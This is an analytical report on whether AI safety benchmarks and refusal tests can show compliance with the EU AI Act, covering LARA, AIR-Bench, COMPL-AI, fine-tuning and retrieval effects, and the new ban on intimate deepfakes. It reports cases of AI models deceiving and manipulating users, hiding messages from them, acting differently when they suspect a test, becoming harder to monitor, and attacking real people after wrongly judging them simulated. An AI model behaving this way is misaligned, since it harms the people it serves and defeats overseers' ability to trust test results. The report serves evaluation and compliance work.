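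The transcripts may contain helpful facts, such as whether she pays the €13 once or every month, how large her pension is, and whether she can cancel. At €13 a month, the upgrade would cost €156 a year, which could matter to someone on a small pension. If a transcript contains none of these facts, the item doesn't state any significant harm, and a fail verdict from the judge model rests on an assumption that there was some. EU rules on unfair commercial practices do not require significant harm, so they may fit this scenario better. A tester who wanted to keep Article 5 could have the agent sell the woman something that uses up most of her savings.

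LARA's manipulation scenario fits its provision better. In one published run, GPT-5.4 persuades a terminally ill customer that a 30-year fixed annuity is the best place for their savings, although it would leave their heirs with nothing. This is plausibly a deceptive technique, because the customer will almost certainly die long before the annuity pays out. The financial harm is large and may be irreversible, and the heirs' loss counts too. Point (a) doesn't require a particular vulnerability, so nobody has to decide whether a terminal illness is a disability, as they might under point (b).

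An AI model plays the customer, so the transcript can't prove that a real person would have believed the advice. But the ban requires only that harm be likely. If a real bank's assistant talked to dying customers this way, the bank would struggle to argue that the ban didn't apply.

### The rest of LARA's AI Act scenarios

In the social-scoring scenario, the landlord's AI agent puts repairs for "undesirable" tenants last. These tenants clearly get worse treatment, but point (c) applies only if an AI system also evaluates or classifies people. If the landlord has already decided who is undesirable, the agent may only be carrying out a human decision.

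In the disclosure scenario, an executive tells an assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. The duty to disclose falls on the provider, and it began to apply more than two months after Aithos published its first results. The human-oversight duties for high-risk uses such as employment don't start until December 2027.

| Scenario | Provision | Main doubt about the match | Possible repair |
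|---|---|---|---|
| Team's emotions from emails | Article 5(1)(f) | No biometric data | Use recordings of video calls |
| Upgrade for an elderly customer | Article 5(1)(b) | Significant harm | Make her potential loss much larger |
| Annuity for a dying customer | Article 5(1)(a) | Whether a real customer would believe the advice | None needed |
| "Undesirable" tenants | Article 5(1)(c) | Whether the AI system classifies anyone | Have the agent sort tenants by their past behaviour |
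| Hiding the AI from a receptionist | Article 50(1) | The duty is the provider's | Use it only for claims about providers |
| Human oversight | High-risk rules | Not yet in force | State the date with the result |

These doubts affect the models' scores more than their ranking. If all ten scenarios count equally, removing the two that every model failed multiplies each model's average by 10/8, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Claude Opus 4.7 would rise from 54% to about 68%, and Kimi K2.6, in last place, from 7% to about 9%. The test would still show which model resists unlawful instructions most often, but the estimate of how often the models did something illegal would change noticeably.

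Lichkovski and colleagues handle this problem better in one respect. The list of unlawful tool settings in EU-Agent-Bench can change with the facts of each request, though this takes more legal work per item.

### AIR-Bench 2024 and COMPL-AI

Larger crosswalks generally have even less room for individual conditions. AIR-Bench 2024 began with eight government regulations, from the EU, the US and China, and 16 company policies. Its developers broke these down into 314 risk categories and wrote 5,694 prompts to cover them. A judge model gave the most credit for a refusal and none for helping. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as an attempt to test models for safety gaps relevant to different jurisdictions, and reports that models' performance varied significantly.

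A category that combines regulations with company policies can help show which topics a model avoids. But the prompts test the category, which omits most of the regulations' legal conditions. A high refusal rate on AIR-Bench therefore can't show which country's law, if any, a deployer would satisfy.

COMPL-AI, also from 2024, covers a wider range of behaviour. LatticeFlow, a startup in Zurich, developed it with research institutions in Bulgaria and Switzerland. They derived technical requirements from six broad principles behind the AI Act, such as transparency and fairness, and assigned existing benchmarks to each requirement. They gave models scores between 0 and 1 and ranked them on a public leaderboard. A news article, *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, calls the framework unofficial and reports that leading models may meet the Act's requirements in some areas but probably not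 in others.

Even that cautious summary claims a bit too much for a deployer. The Act's requirements, such as those on data and human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems, but COMPL-AI tested models rather than systems. The Act sets no pass mark on these benchmarks, so nobody can tell from the law whether a fairness score of 0.8 is enough. Both crosswalks are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have long since replaced the models tested and the EU has amended the Act.

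### Bench-2-CoP and the gaps in public benchmarks

Prandi and colleagues instead started with questions that developers already used and asked which legal categories, if any, each was relevant to. Their categories come from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which lists features that makers of the most capable models should consider when they assess systemic risk. There are 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate. One propensity, "lawlessness", is a tendency to suggest or facilitate illegal activities.

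The researchers chose the benchmarks by reviewing the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out tests of pure coding and mathematics, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. This gave them 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Human experts labelled a sample of 597, and the researchers used these labels to validate a language model that classified the rest.

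On average, 61.6% of the benchmarks' relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are insufficient for the risk assessment the rules require.

That conclusion is hard to dispute for these six benchmarks. MMLU, a general knowledge test, supplies 59% of the questions, and a trivia question won't show whether a model would try to evade its overseers. But the six don't represent everything that was available. The review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but the final set includes neither that test nor public collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench. The finding of zero coverage therefore applies to the general benchmarks that developers liked to report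 in 2025, and less clearly to safety testing as a whole.

The coverage figures may also be too high. Hallucination is defined as presenting false or unsupported information as fact, so almost any factual question can count as a test of it.

BBQ, a benchmark about social bias, supplies 30% of the questions. But if the propensities' shares add up to 100%, hallucination and unreliability leave only about 7% for all the others, including "discriminatory bias". Either the classifier put many of the bias questions under another heading, or the averaging gives BBQ very little weight. An auditor would want to see how the classifier labelled BBQ before relying on the totals.

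Coverage at this level would be of limited use to an employer anyway, because it shows only whether a benchmark contains any questions on a subject such as manipulation. Someone still has to check those questions against each condition in Article 5 to find out whether they describe what it bans.

### How the open pipeline produces a grade

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) also uses the Code of Practice, but turns the results into letter grades. Its developers grouped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They did the mapping themselves, with the help of an existing catalogue of AI risks, by linking each benchmark to specific harms and each harm to one of the four risks. They kept the benchmarks that they judged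 to give the clearest evidence.

The pipeline goes through several stages:

1. It gives the model each item as published. These results don't count towards the grade, because models may have seen public test items during training.
2. It changes the item in four ways: new wording, a more or less formal style, a different framing, and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider its answer.
3. It puts the request into a realistic work setting, with a system prompt, invented documents and some pressure to complete the task.
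4. It scores each response by the original benchmark's criterion. Two judge models apply the criterion where no fixed rule or reference answer exists.
5. It combines the scores from the changed items and the work settings, either as an average or by taking each item's lowest score.
6. It converts the total into one of 15 grades, from F- to A+.

The choice in step 5 makes a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 scores 88 out of 100 on average and 73 in the worst case. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average 72, but in the worst case Llama drops to 36 and Qwen to 49. Part of the drop is automatic, because the lowest of several varying scores is always below their average. But Llama drops further than Qwen, which suggests that some models with the same average are much less consistent than others.

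Users of the dashboard can also include the model's general capability, on the reasoning that a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. With safety score $s$, capability $c$ and a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}.$$

At $w = 0$, a capable model with $s = 88$ and $c = 60$ leads a weaker one with $s = 60$ and $c = 20$ by 88 to 60. At $w = 0.5$ it trails by 59 to 69, even though neither model's behaviour has changed. A compliance claim should not use this weighting, because the bans in Article 5 don't become stricter as a model gets better at mathematics, though it might be a sensible way to think about risk to society.

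The mapping seems weakest for manipulation. A human rater compared a sample of altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm across all four risks. For manipulation, only four of the eight reworded items and four of the eight with a changed style did, although all eight with a changed work setting did. These samples are tiny, but the result is plausible because a small change in phrasing can turn manipulation into ordinary persuasion. The judge models' ratings also matched human ratings less closely for manipulation than for the other risks.

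"Manipulation" also means different things in the Code and in Article 5. The pipeline's category covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions. One test item is a request for an AI that produces coordinated propaganda against feminist movements. Article 5(1)(a) can apply when a system deceives a single customer about an annuity. A model could get an A for refusing to write propaganda and still mislead that customer. The grade is also poor evidence about a deployer because it concerns risks that the model's maker must assess.

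The researchers don't claim that the dashboard is good evidence of legal compliance. They write that it isn't a complete measure of systemic risk or compliance, that it isn't meant to certify anyone, and that experts may reasonably disagree with their mapping. Of the 21 users they surveyed, 20 rated their understanding of what a score represents highly, but only 10 did so for what a score doesn't represent. A disclaimer may therefore not do much to stop people from reading a B+ as a judgment about legal compliance.

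### Crosswalks as screening tools

Crosswalks can still be useful for screening products, that is, deciding which to reject early and which to examine more closely. They are cheap compared with a legal review, and a rough match may be enough to reveal a problem. Daan Henselmans, Aithos's research director, recommends this kind of use in Raconteur's *AI agents consistently violate EU law*. He advises companies to test their own AI-based systems in realistic scenarios before deployment, and offers LARA as a free tool for doing so.

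A crosswalk's value as a screen depends on whether its items are broader or narrower than the law. Broader items mostly cause false alarms, because a model that refuses even to infer moods from emails, which may be lawful, will probably also refuse to infer them from a transcript tagged "[shouting]". That is a reasonable guess, though nobody has shown that it always holds. Items that miss part of what the law covers are more dangerous, because a product can pass them all and still do the banned thing. The vendor's 980 typed questions differ from the Commission's reading in both directions, since they include text that the ban may not cover and leave out voices, which it does cover.

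A screen also has to give different results for different products. Every model failed LARA's emotion scenario, so the scenario couldn't help anyone choose between them. The result was still a useful warning that an employer shouldn't count on the model to stop a manager who asks for this kind of analysis.

Two people quoted by Raconteur object to treating such results as findings about legality. Kevin Schawinski, who runs the AI governance company Modulos, argues that a language model "is not a lawful or unlawful thing". Ojas Rege of OneTrust notes that an organisation can use a compliant model in ways that break the rules. Both companies sell software for controlling how organisations use AI, so they benefit if buyers believe this. But the objection is right, because Article 5's conditions include facts about use that no model score measures.

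A bad result on a well-matched item therefore justifies looking closer or adding a control much more strongly than a good result justifies ending the review. The call-centre employer could ask the vendor to report the 20 tagged transcripts separately from the 980 typed questions. Even if the model had refused all 20, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate would be about 14%. To lower that bound to 1%, the vendor would need to write about 300 such items, have lawyers confirm that they describe what the ban covers, and find that the model refuses them all.

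## Judging whether a model's result holds for the deployed system

Even if the vendor wrote 300 well-matched items and the model refused them all, the employer would learn only about the model. Whether the employer's call centre obeys the ban on inferring workers' emotions also depends on the rest of the system, as two hypothetical call centres show.

In one example, a product's language model refuses every request to infer an emotion, but a separate voice classifier in the same product scores each call-centre agent's anger from the sound of the call and shows the score to supervisors. The employer breaches the ban even if nobody asks the language model anything.

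In the other case, the language model never refuses to label anyone's mood, but the system analyses only customers' voices. The workplace ban doesn't cover customers, so the employer doesn't breach it.

| | Employer breaches the workplace ban | Employer doesn't breach it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model refuses every emotion request** | A separate voice classifier scores agents' anger | Nothing else in use infers agents' emotions |
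| **Model never refuses** | A supervisor has it label agents' anger from recordings | The system analyses only customers' voices |

All four combinations can occur, so the refusal rate can't settle the question by itself. It is useful evidence only where the prohibited result could come only from the model's own answers. Even then, the employer needs to know whether the model refuses in the product as it did in the test.

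### What changes between the test and the product

At least eight things can differ, and the employer controls only some of them.

| What changes | Who usually changes it | How the employer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Operator instructions | Vendor, or the employer's administrators | The current system prompt differs from a dated copy of the one in the test |
| Fine-tuning | Vendor | Usually only by asking the vendor whether it tested the model before or after fine-tuning |
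| Retrieved data | Employer | A new data source appears in the settings, or new kinds of document in the logs |
| Tools | Vendor or employer | The product asks for new permissions, or the logs show new actions |
| Filters | Model's maker or vendor | The number of blocked requests jumps or drops |
| Language | Staff and customers | Call records show languages that the test left out |
| Conversation length | Staff and customers | Logs show conversations much longer than the test's |
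| Model version | Model's maker or vendor | The version identifier changes or, if the vendor hides it, the answers to a fixed set of requests change |

#### Operator instructions

A vendor may test a model with no system prompt, or with one that stresses caution, and then ship it with instructions to be as useful to supervisors as possible. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the effect of such changes by giving 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, including some that stressed answering and some that stressed refusing.

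A refusal rate mixes two things that they measured separately. One is how well a model's refusals distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, written $d'$. The other is how reluctant the model is to refuse anything at all, written $c$. If the model refuses a share $H$ of unsafe requests and a share $F$ of safe ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

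The choice of model made by far the largest difference to $d'$. The system prompts mostly changed $c$, which averaged 0.55 when they stressed answering and 0.30 when they stressed refusing. For a model with a typical $d'$ of 2.37, that drop in $c$ raises the refusal rate from roughly 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. A vendor could therefore improve its reported refusal rate by rewriting the test's system prompt, without making the model any better at recognising what it should refuse. The prompts shifted $c$ in the same direction in all 13 models, but the three strongest models answered at most 30 requests each.

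Instructions that set a goal can have a larger effect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro talk with people about public policy while covertly trying to win them over. When the system prompt told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such tactic. When the prompt gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8% of replies still contained one. So an employer that instructs its assistant to move undecided customers towards the premium plan may get some manipulation without asking for it.

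The goal can also change the kind of manipulation. In *CogManip* (2026), instructions to steer users or make them more dependent pushed the model DeepSeek-V3.2 towards covert emotional tactics. A test that only checks for false statements would miss these tactics. Instructions that stressed compliance tended to reduce the more serious manipulation.

However, a user can make an unlawful request even when the system prompt contains none. Aithos points out that in LARA's emotion scenario, the request came from an individual user, not from the deployer's instructions.

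#### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on examples from a particular kind of work. The call-centre vendor, for instance, might fine-tune its model on old coaching notes. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers don't know this (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025).

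*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four small open models on harmless material, in 16 combinations of model and subject. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of them, but by very different amounts. Training on mathematics never lowered the rate by more than 5.6 percentage points, while training on code lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another.

In one case study, which is close to a legal question, they fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used characteristics such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 67% to 96%. After repairs, the general refusal rate was 97.5%, higher than before the fine-tuning, yet 83% of the answers to the lending prompts still contained such justifications. Judging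 from the percentages, there were probably only about 24 lending prompts, so the results for them are imprecise. Even so, someone who looked only at the general refusal rate would have thought the repaired assistant safer than the original.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit from the medical training. So an employer that learns its vendor has fine-tuned a model knows that the old result is out of date, but not by how much.

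Retesting a fine-tuned model may not give a reliable result. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models can answer safety prompts incoherently and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Results also depend on the benchmark. After medical fine-tuning, one of Seth and colleagues' models refused 80% of HarmBench requests and 22% of AdvBench requests.

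#### Retrieved data

Many products look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested 11 models on more than 5,000 harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave far more unsafe answers with the passages. For Llama 3 8B, unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Only about 5% of the retrieved sets of passages contained a harmful answer, and Llama still answered unsafely 7.9% of the time when the set was harmless. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit.

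Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, looked for the cause by controlling which documents five open models received. All five gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the answer to the harmful question. Documents on the same topic but without the answer increased unsafe answers in only two models, and all five models were safest with random documents. This suggests that harmless documents weaken the safeguards of some models but not others, and that extra text alone isn't the cause.

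The call centre resembles the worst condition tested. If a supervisor asks how agent 14 felt on Tuesday, the assistant will retrieve agent 14's calls from Tuesday, which contain the answer. A test using the same question with no calls attached would probably give too favourable a result.

#### Tools and filters

A model with tools can act as well as write. *SafetyDrift* (2026) tracked AI agents step by step as they moved from mild problems to outright violations. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, each committed violations in 60% of data-handling runs and in every run that involved communicating research, but in 5% or fewer of the system administration and debugging runs. This evidence is weak, because Haiku had only 19 runs and both models come from the same company, but it suggests that the task and the available tools can matter more than the choice of model.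 If so, connecting the assistant to the personnel system might change the employer's risk more than switching models would.

Filters can make a product safer than its test result implies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of models without the cyber safeguards included in their released versions, which is standard practice for that kind of test. But a filter catches only what it was designed to catch, so one built for cyberattacks won't block a mood label. Willing (2026), in *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios*, an article for the customer service trade, concludes from LARA's results that safeguards in the application may matter as much as the choice of model. For the emotion ban, one such safeguard would be to keep the agents' audio away from the emotion component, which doesn't require the model to refuse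 anything.

#### Language, long conversations and updates

Much of this research uses English. All the harmful questions in RAG-Safety-Bench, for example, are in English, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models would answer a supervisor in Lyon who writes in French.

Results can differ between countries too. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments in the UK, the US and India, measuring how often conversations with the model changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. The experiments measured people's reactions, not refusals, but the ban on manipulation depends partly on how people react.

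The evidence on long conversations is mixed. An and colleagues found that models tended to become less safe as they received more documents, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite several earlier studies in which models were more likely to answer harmful questions in long contexts. Yet in their own experiment, long but irrelevant material made the models safer. A conversation's content probably matters more than its length, so an hour spent discussing one agent's difficult calls is a worse sign than an hour on holiday rotas.

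A vendor can replace the model without any visible sign by keeping the product's name. A single update can shift a result noticeably, as when Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54% on LARA and its successor scored 63%. Settings can change too. For Larsen's four small models, the share of requests with inconsistent results rose from an average of 7.8% at temperature zero to 19.4% at 1.0, so a product that ships at 1.0 will behave less consistently than it did when tested at zero.

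### When harmless requests add up

A refusal test grades one request or one task at a time. But an organisation can also reach a prohibited result through a series of requests that no sensible model would refuse:

1. Every Friday, a supervisor asks the assistant to summarise each agent's calls and rate how courteous the agent was, from 1 to 5.
2. The system saves the summaries in each agent's file.
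3. After six months, an analyst asks for a table of all the ratings.
4. A spreadsheet turns the table into an average for each agent.
5. The company's housing office, which has fewer flats than applicants, turns down everyone with an average below 3.

An AI system has now evaluated people's behaviour over a period of time, and the result has led to worse treatment in an unrelated context. These are the main conditions of the ban on social scoring. Nobody asked the assistant for a social score, and the housing office may never have used the assistant.

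The model could not have prevented this by being more careful. A single rating for coaching purposes is probably lawful, and a model that refused to give one would be of little use to the call centre. The analyst did not mention housing when asking for the table. Even if the vendor added thousands of items about social scoring to its test, the refusal rate would still be at least 98%.

Something similar can happen within a single task when an agent takes many steps on its own. In *SafetyDrift*, Sonnet moved from a mild state to a violation at 11.9% of opportunities. At that rate, an agent that otherwise stayed in the mild state would have about a 47% chance of committing a violation within five steps ($1 - 0.881^5$). Someone who checked each step separately might find nothing alarming until the violation itself.

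To notice this kind of accumulation, the employer has to track the outputs as well as the requests. It needs to know who receives the ratings, how long the system keeps them and what decisions they are used in. This information is in file permissions and other departments' procedures, which the vendor normally can't see.

### Models that suspect a test

A test result is also less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses figures that Anthropic published for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of audit transcripts, researchers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic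 said little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. An employer therefore can't assume that watching the model at work will reveal differences between its test behaviour and its ordinary behaviour.

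How much suspicion could distort a refusal rate depends on how common it is. Suppose that a model suspects a test in a share $q$ of the runs and refuses every time it does. If the overall refusal rate is 98%, its refusal rate when it suspects nothing is

$$r = \frac{0.98 - q}{1 - q}.$$

With $q$ at 43%, $r$ is still 96.5%, but it falls to 80% with $q$ at 90% and to zero with $q$ at 98%. These are worst cases, because a suspicious model may well refuse no more often than an unsuspecting one. Even so, an employer should ask its vendor how often the model appeared to suspect a test, because a reported 98% is fairly robust if suspicion was rare but nearly worthless if it was almost universal.

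Models that suspect a situation isn't real don't always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to believe that nothing was real.

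For a compliance claim, a failure should normally count in full, but a pass should count for less if the model may have recognised the test. Test items are usually recognisable by their invented company names, tidy data and requests that go straight to the forbidden subject. Items built from the employer's ordinary work would be harder to recognise.

### What a small failure rate means at volume

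Suppose that none of these differences applies and that the result carries over to the product exactly. Three hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. If the call centre's assistant handles 200,000 conversations a year, the number that go wrong could be as high as

$$200{,}000 \times 0.01 = 2{,}000.$$

The number of conversations to multiply by the failure rate depends on the ban. For manipulation, it may be all 200,000, if the assistant tries to sell customers something in every conversation. For emotion inference, only conversations in which someone asks about an agent's mood count. If there are 1,000 of those, the upper limit is 10 failures. The vendor can supply the failure rate, but only the employer's records can show how often the situation arises.

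A bad conversation also isn't necessarily a breach. A manipulative sales pitch breaks the manipulation ban only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely, so many of the 2,000 might be lawful. The emotion ban has no such condition, so each of the 10 could be a breach.

Failures won't be spread evenly across the year. If one supervisor finds a wording that gets past the refusal and saves it as a template, the model may fail every time that supervisor uses it. Repeated attempts also make at least one failure more likely. A model that fails on 2% of attempts would fail at least once in ten attempts about 18% of the time, if the attempts were independent ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). A test that tries each request once doesn't measure this risk.

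### Does a strongly refusing model make every product safer?

A vendor could reply that this is too pessimistic, because a product built on a model that refuses readily should be safer than the same product built on one that doesn't, whatever the instructions, data and tools. On this view, the employer should choose the model with the highest refusal rate and expect a lower risk everywhere.

There is decent evidence that differences between models carry over to the systems built on them. Nakao and Takemoto had 72 models control the same simulated hospital robot and gave each of them 270 harmful instructions. The median violation rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, so the choice of model made a large difference within one system. In An and colleagues' experiments, the order from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same once the models had documents to work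 with. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the choice of model affected how well refusals tracked unsafe requests much more than the system prompt did.

A model can even resist instructions to act against the user. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six models an inbox to sort and a hidden instruction to keep messages on certain topics from the user. Claude rarely did so, even when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation. With the same permission, four of the other five models misrouted those messages far more often than other messages.

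The same study also shows the limits of the argument. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in five other tasks, including bargaining, debating and selling. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means no relationship. Claude ranked only in the middle when selling a product or arguing a case. In the sales task, the rate of misleading answers depended more on whether the product was defective than on what the instructions permitted. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B was the third safest of five models without documents and the least safe when given documents that contained the answer.

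The vendor's argument therefore holds under fairly specific conditions. The prohibited result must depend on an answer that the model could decline to give, and the model must be able to recognise the request as one it should decline. The task must be similar enough to the tested one that the models would rank in the same order. Staff must not take refused work to a tool that refuses less often. An office where staff type questions to a single assistant and use no other AI product might meet all these conditions.

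The call centre with the voice classifier doesn't meet them. Suppose that each month its supervisors ask the language model about agents' moods 100 times and the classifier scores 5,000 calls. Replacing a model that refuses 98% of these requests with one that refuses them all would reduce prohibited inferences from 5,002 to 5,000 a month.

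## Finding the laws that give refusal evidence weight

Choosing a model that refuses well is no defence for the employer with the voice classifier, because the ban on inferring workers' emotions has no exception for organisations with good safeguards. Safeguards do matter legally under some other rules, mostly for the companies that supply AI. The clearest example is the newest part of Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

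### The ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material

The European Union's July 2026 amendment added two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as defined in an EU criminal law directive (2011/93/EU).

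The change covers general image generators and chatbots as well as "nudifiers", apps that remove the clothes from a photo, as Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. News reports often describe it simply as a ban on nudifiers. The case that drew the most public attention involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which people used in early 2026 to make sexualised images of others, including children.

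Point (ba) has limits that make some test items irrelevant. Recital 12 of the amendment (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, people who aren't identifiable, and partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. So a model's refusals to draw cartoon nudes are not evidence about this ban. The setting needn't be realistic, so the ban would cover a believable nude of a real person standing on the moon. Under Article 5(1b), the ban doesn't cover editing an existing intimate picture if the edit neither exposes more of the body nor changes the nature of the sexual activity.

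### When a provider breaches the ban

Article 5(1a) sets different conditions for supplying a system and for using one. Supplying it is prohibited if making such material is the system's intended purpose. For any other system, supply is prohibited only if all of the following are true:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of how the system is built or what it can do.
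- A user can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

The provider of a capable image generator can hardly claim that such requests were unforeseeable, so most disputes will probably be about the safeguards. Recital 12 lists refusal training as one possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and giving people a way to report material. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material.

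A refusal test is one way to show this. Suppose the call-centre vendor adds an image generator to its assistant so that managers can make training posters. Lawyers write 1,000 requests to undress identifiable people, and the product refuses 980. The 98% refusal rate is direct evidence about a condition of the ban, and the test covers the product rather than the model alone.

It may still not be high enough. Neither the article nor the recital sets a threshold. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a

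$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

chance of getting at least one image. An outcome that a persistent user gets more often than not looks reproducible. The recital also expects safeguards to allow for foreseeable ways round them, so a test that asks once and accepts the first refusal leaves out part of what the provider has to show.

Filters count too, because the condition applies to the whole system. If the model fails to refuse a share $a$ of requests and an output filter misses a share $b$ of the resulting images, the share of requests that get an image through to the user is $ab$, provided the two fail independently. With $a$ at 2% and $b$ at 5%, that is 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 5%. The real figure could be much higher if the same trick defeats both, so the provider should measure the two together. A model that never refuses could be part of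 a lawful product if the filters are good enough, since the recital doesn't require refusal training.

A test before release can't show that the provider corrects misuse. A provider with an excellent score in November could be in breach by February if it ignored users' reports in January. Better evidence would be the dates of the reports and repairs, and a retest using the misuse requests that had succeeded.

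Openly released models are a harder case, because their developer can't monitor or repair the copies that other people run. A developer that publishes only a model may be outside the ban, since Article 5 applies to AI systems. For systems, under recital 12, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released them. Koever reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse. On her reading, anyone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards is responsible for the result as a new system.

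The amendment's wording is less definite, because it doesn't define "significant technical modification". Even routine fine-tuning on harmless material can greatly weaken a model's refusals, and it isn't obvious whether such fine-tuning counts. The Commission may settle the question in its guidelines on the new bans. It published a draft on the day the bans took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

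### When a deployer breaches the ban

A deployer breaches the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out separate conditions for deployers and providers, and the deployer's condition does not mention safeguards.

Under Recital 12, an employer that makes only training posters acts lawfully even if the image generator has no safeguards, and an accidental nude isn't a breach. But an employer that sets out to make a nude picture of a worker breaches the ban even if it has to get around excellent safeguards. The vendor's 980 refusals are therefore important to the vendor's case but nearly irrelevant to the employer's.

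| Fact | Vendor's case | Employer's case |
|---|---|---|
| The product refuses 98% of well-matched requests | Supports the claim that the safeguards are adequate, but may not be enough | Doesn't show what the employer uses the product for |
| The product refuses nothing and has no other safeguards | Probably a breach | No breach if the employer makes only posters |
| A manager rewords a request until the product undresses a colleague | Misuse that the vendor must correct once it knows | Strong evidence of a prohibited purpose, if the manager was acting for the employer |
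| A request for a poster unexpectedly produces a nude | A fault to investigate | No breach |

A manager who makes the picture for private reasons probably isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law would be the more likely route against that manager, and according to recital 15, the new bans don't prevent prosecution.

As under the older bans, refusals can also count against the employer, so better safeguards can weaken its defence. A log showing eleven refused attempts before a nude picture would make it hard to call the picture an accident, and even a high refusal rate suggests that someone needed effort to get it.

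### Testing the safeguards lawfully

Testing for this ban poses an unusual problem because a failed test produces the banned material. For pictures of adults, a tester can avoid this by using the face of someone who doesn't exist. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes such a test of ten nudifier sites. None rejected the AI-generated photo over its content, eight started undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy.

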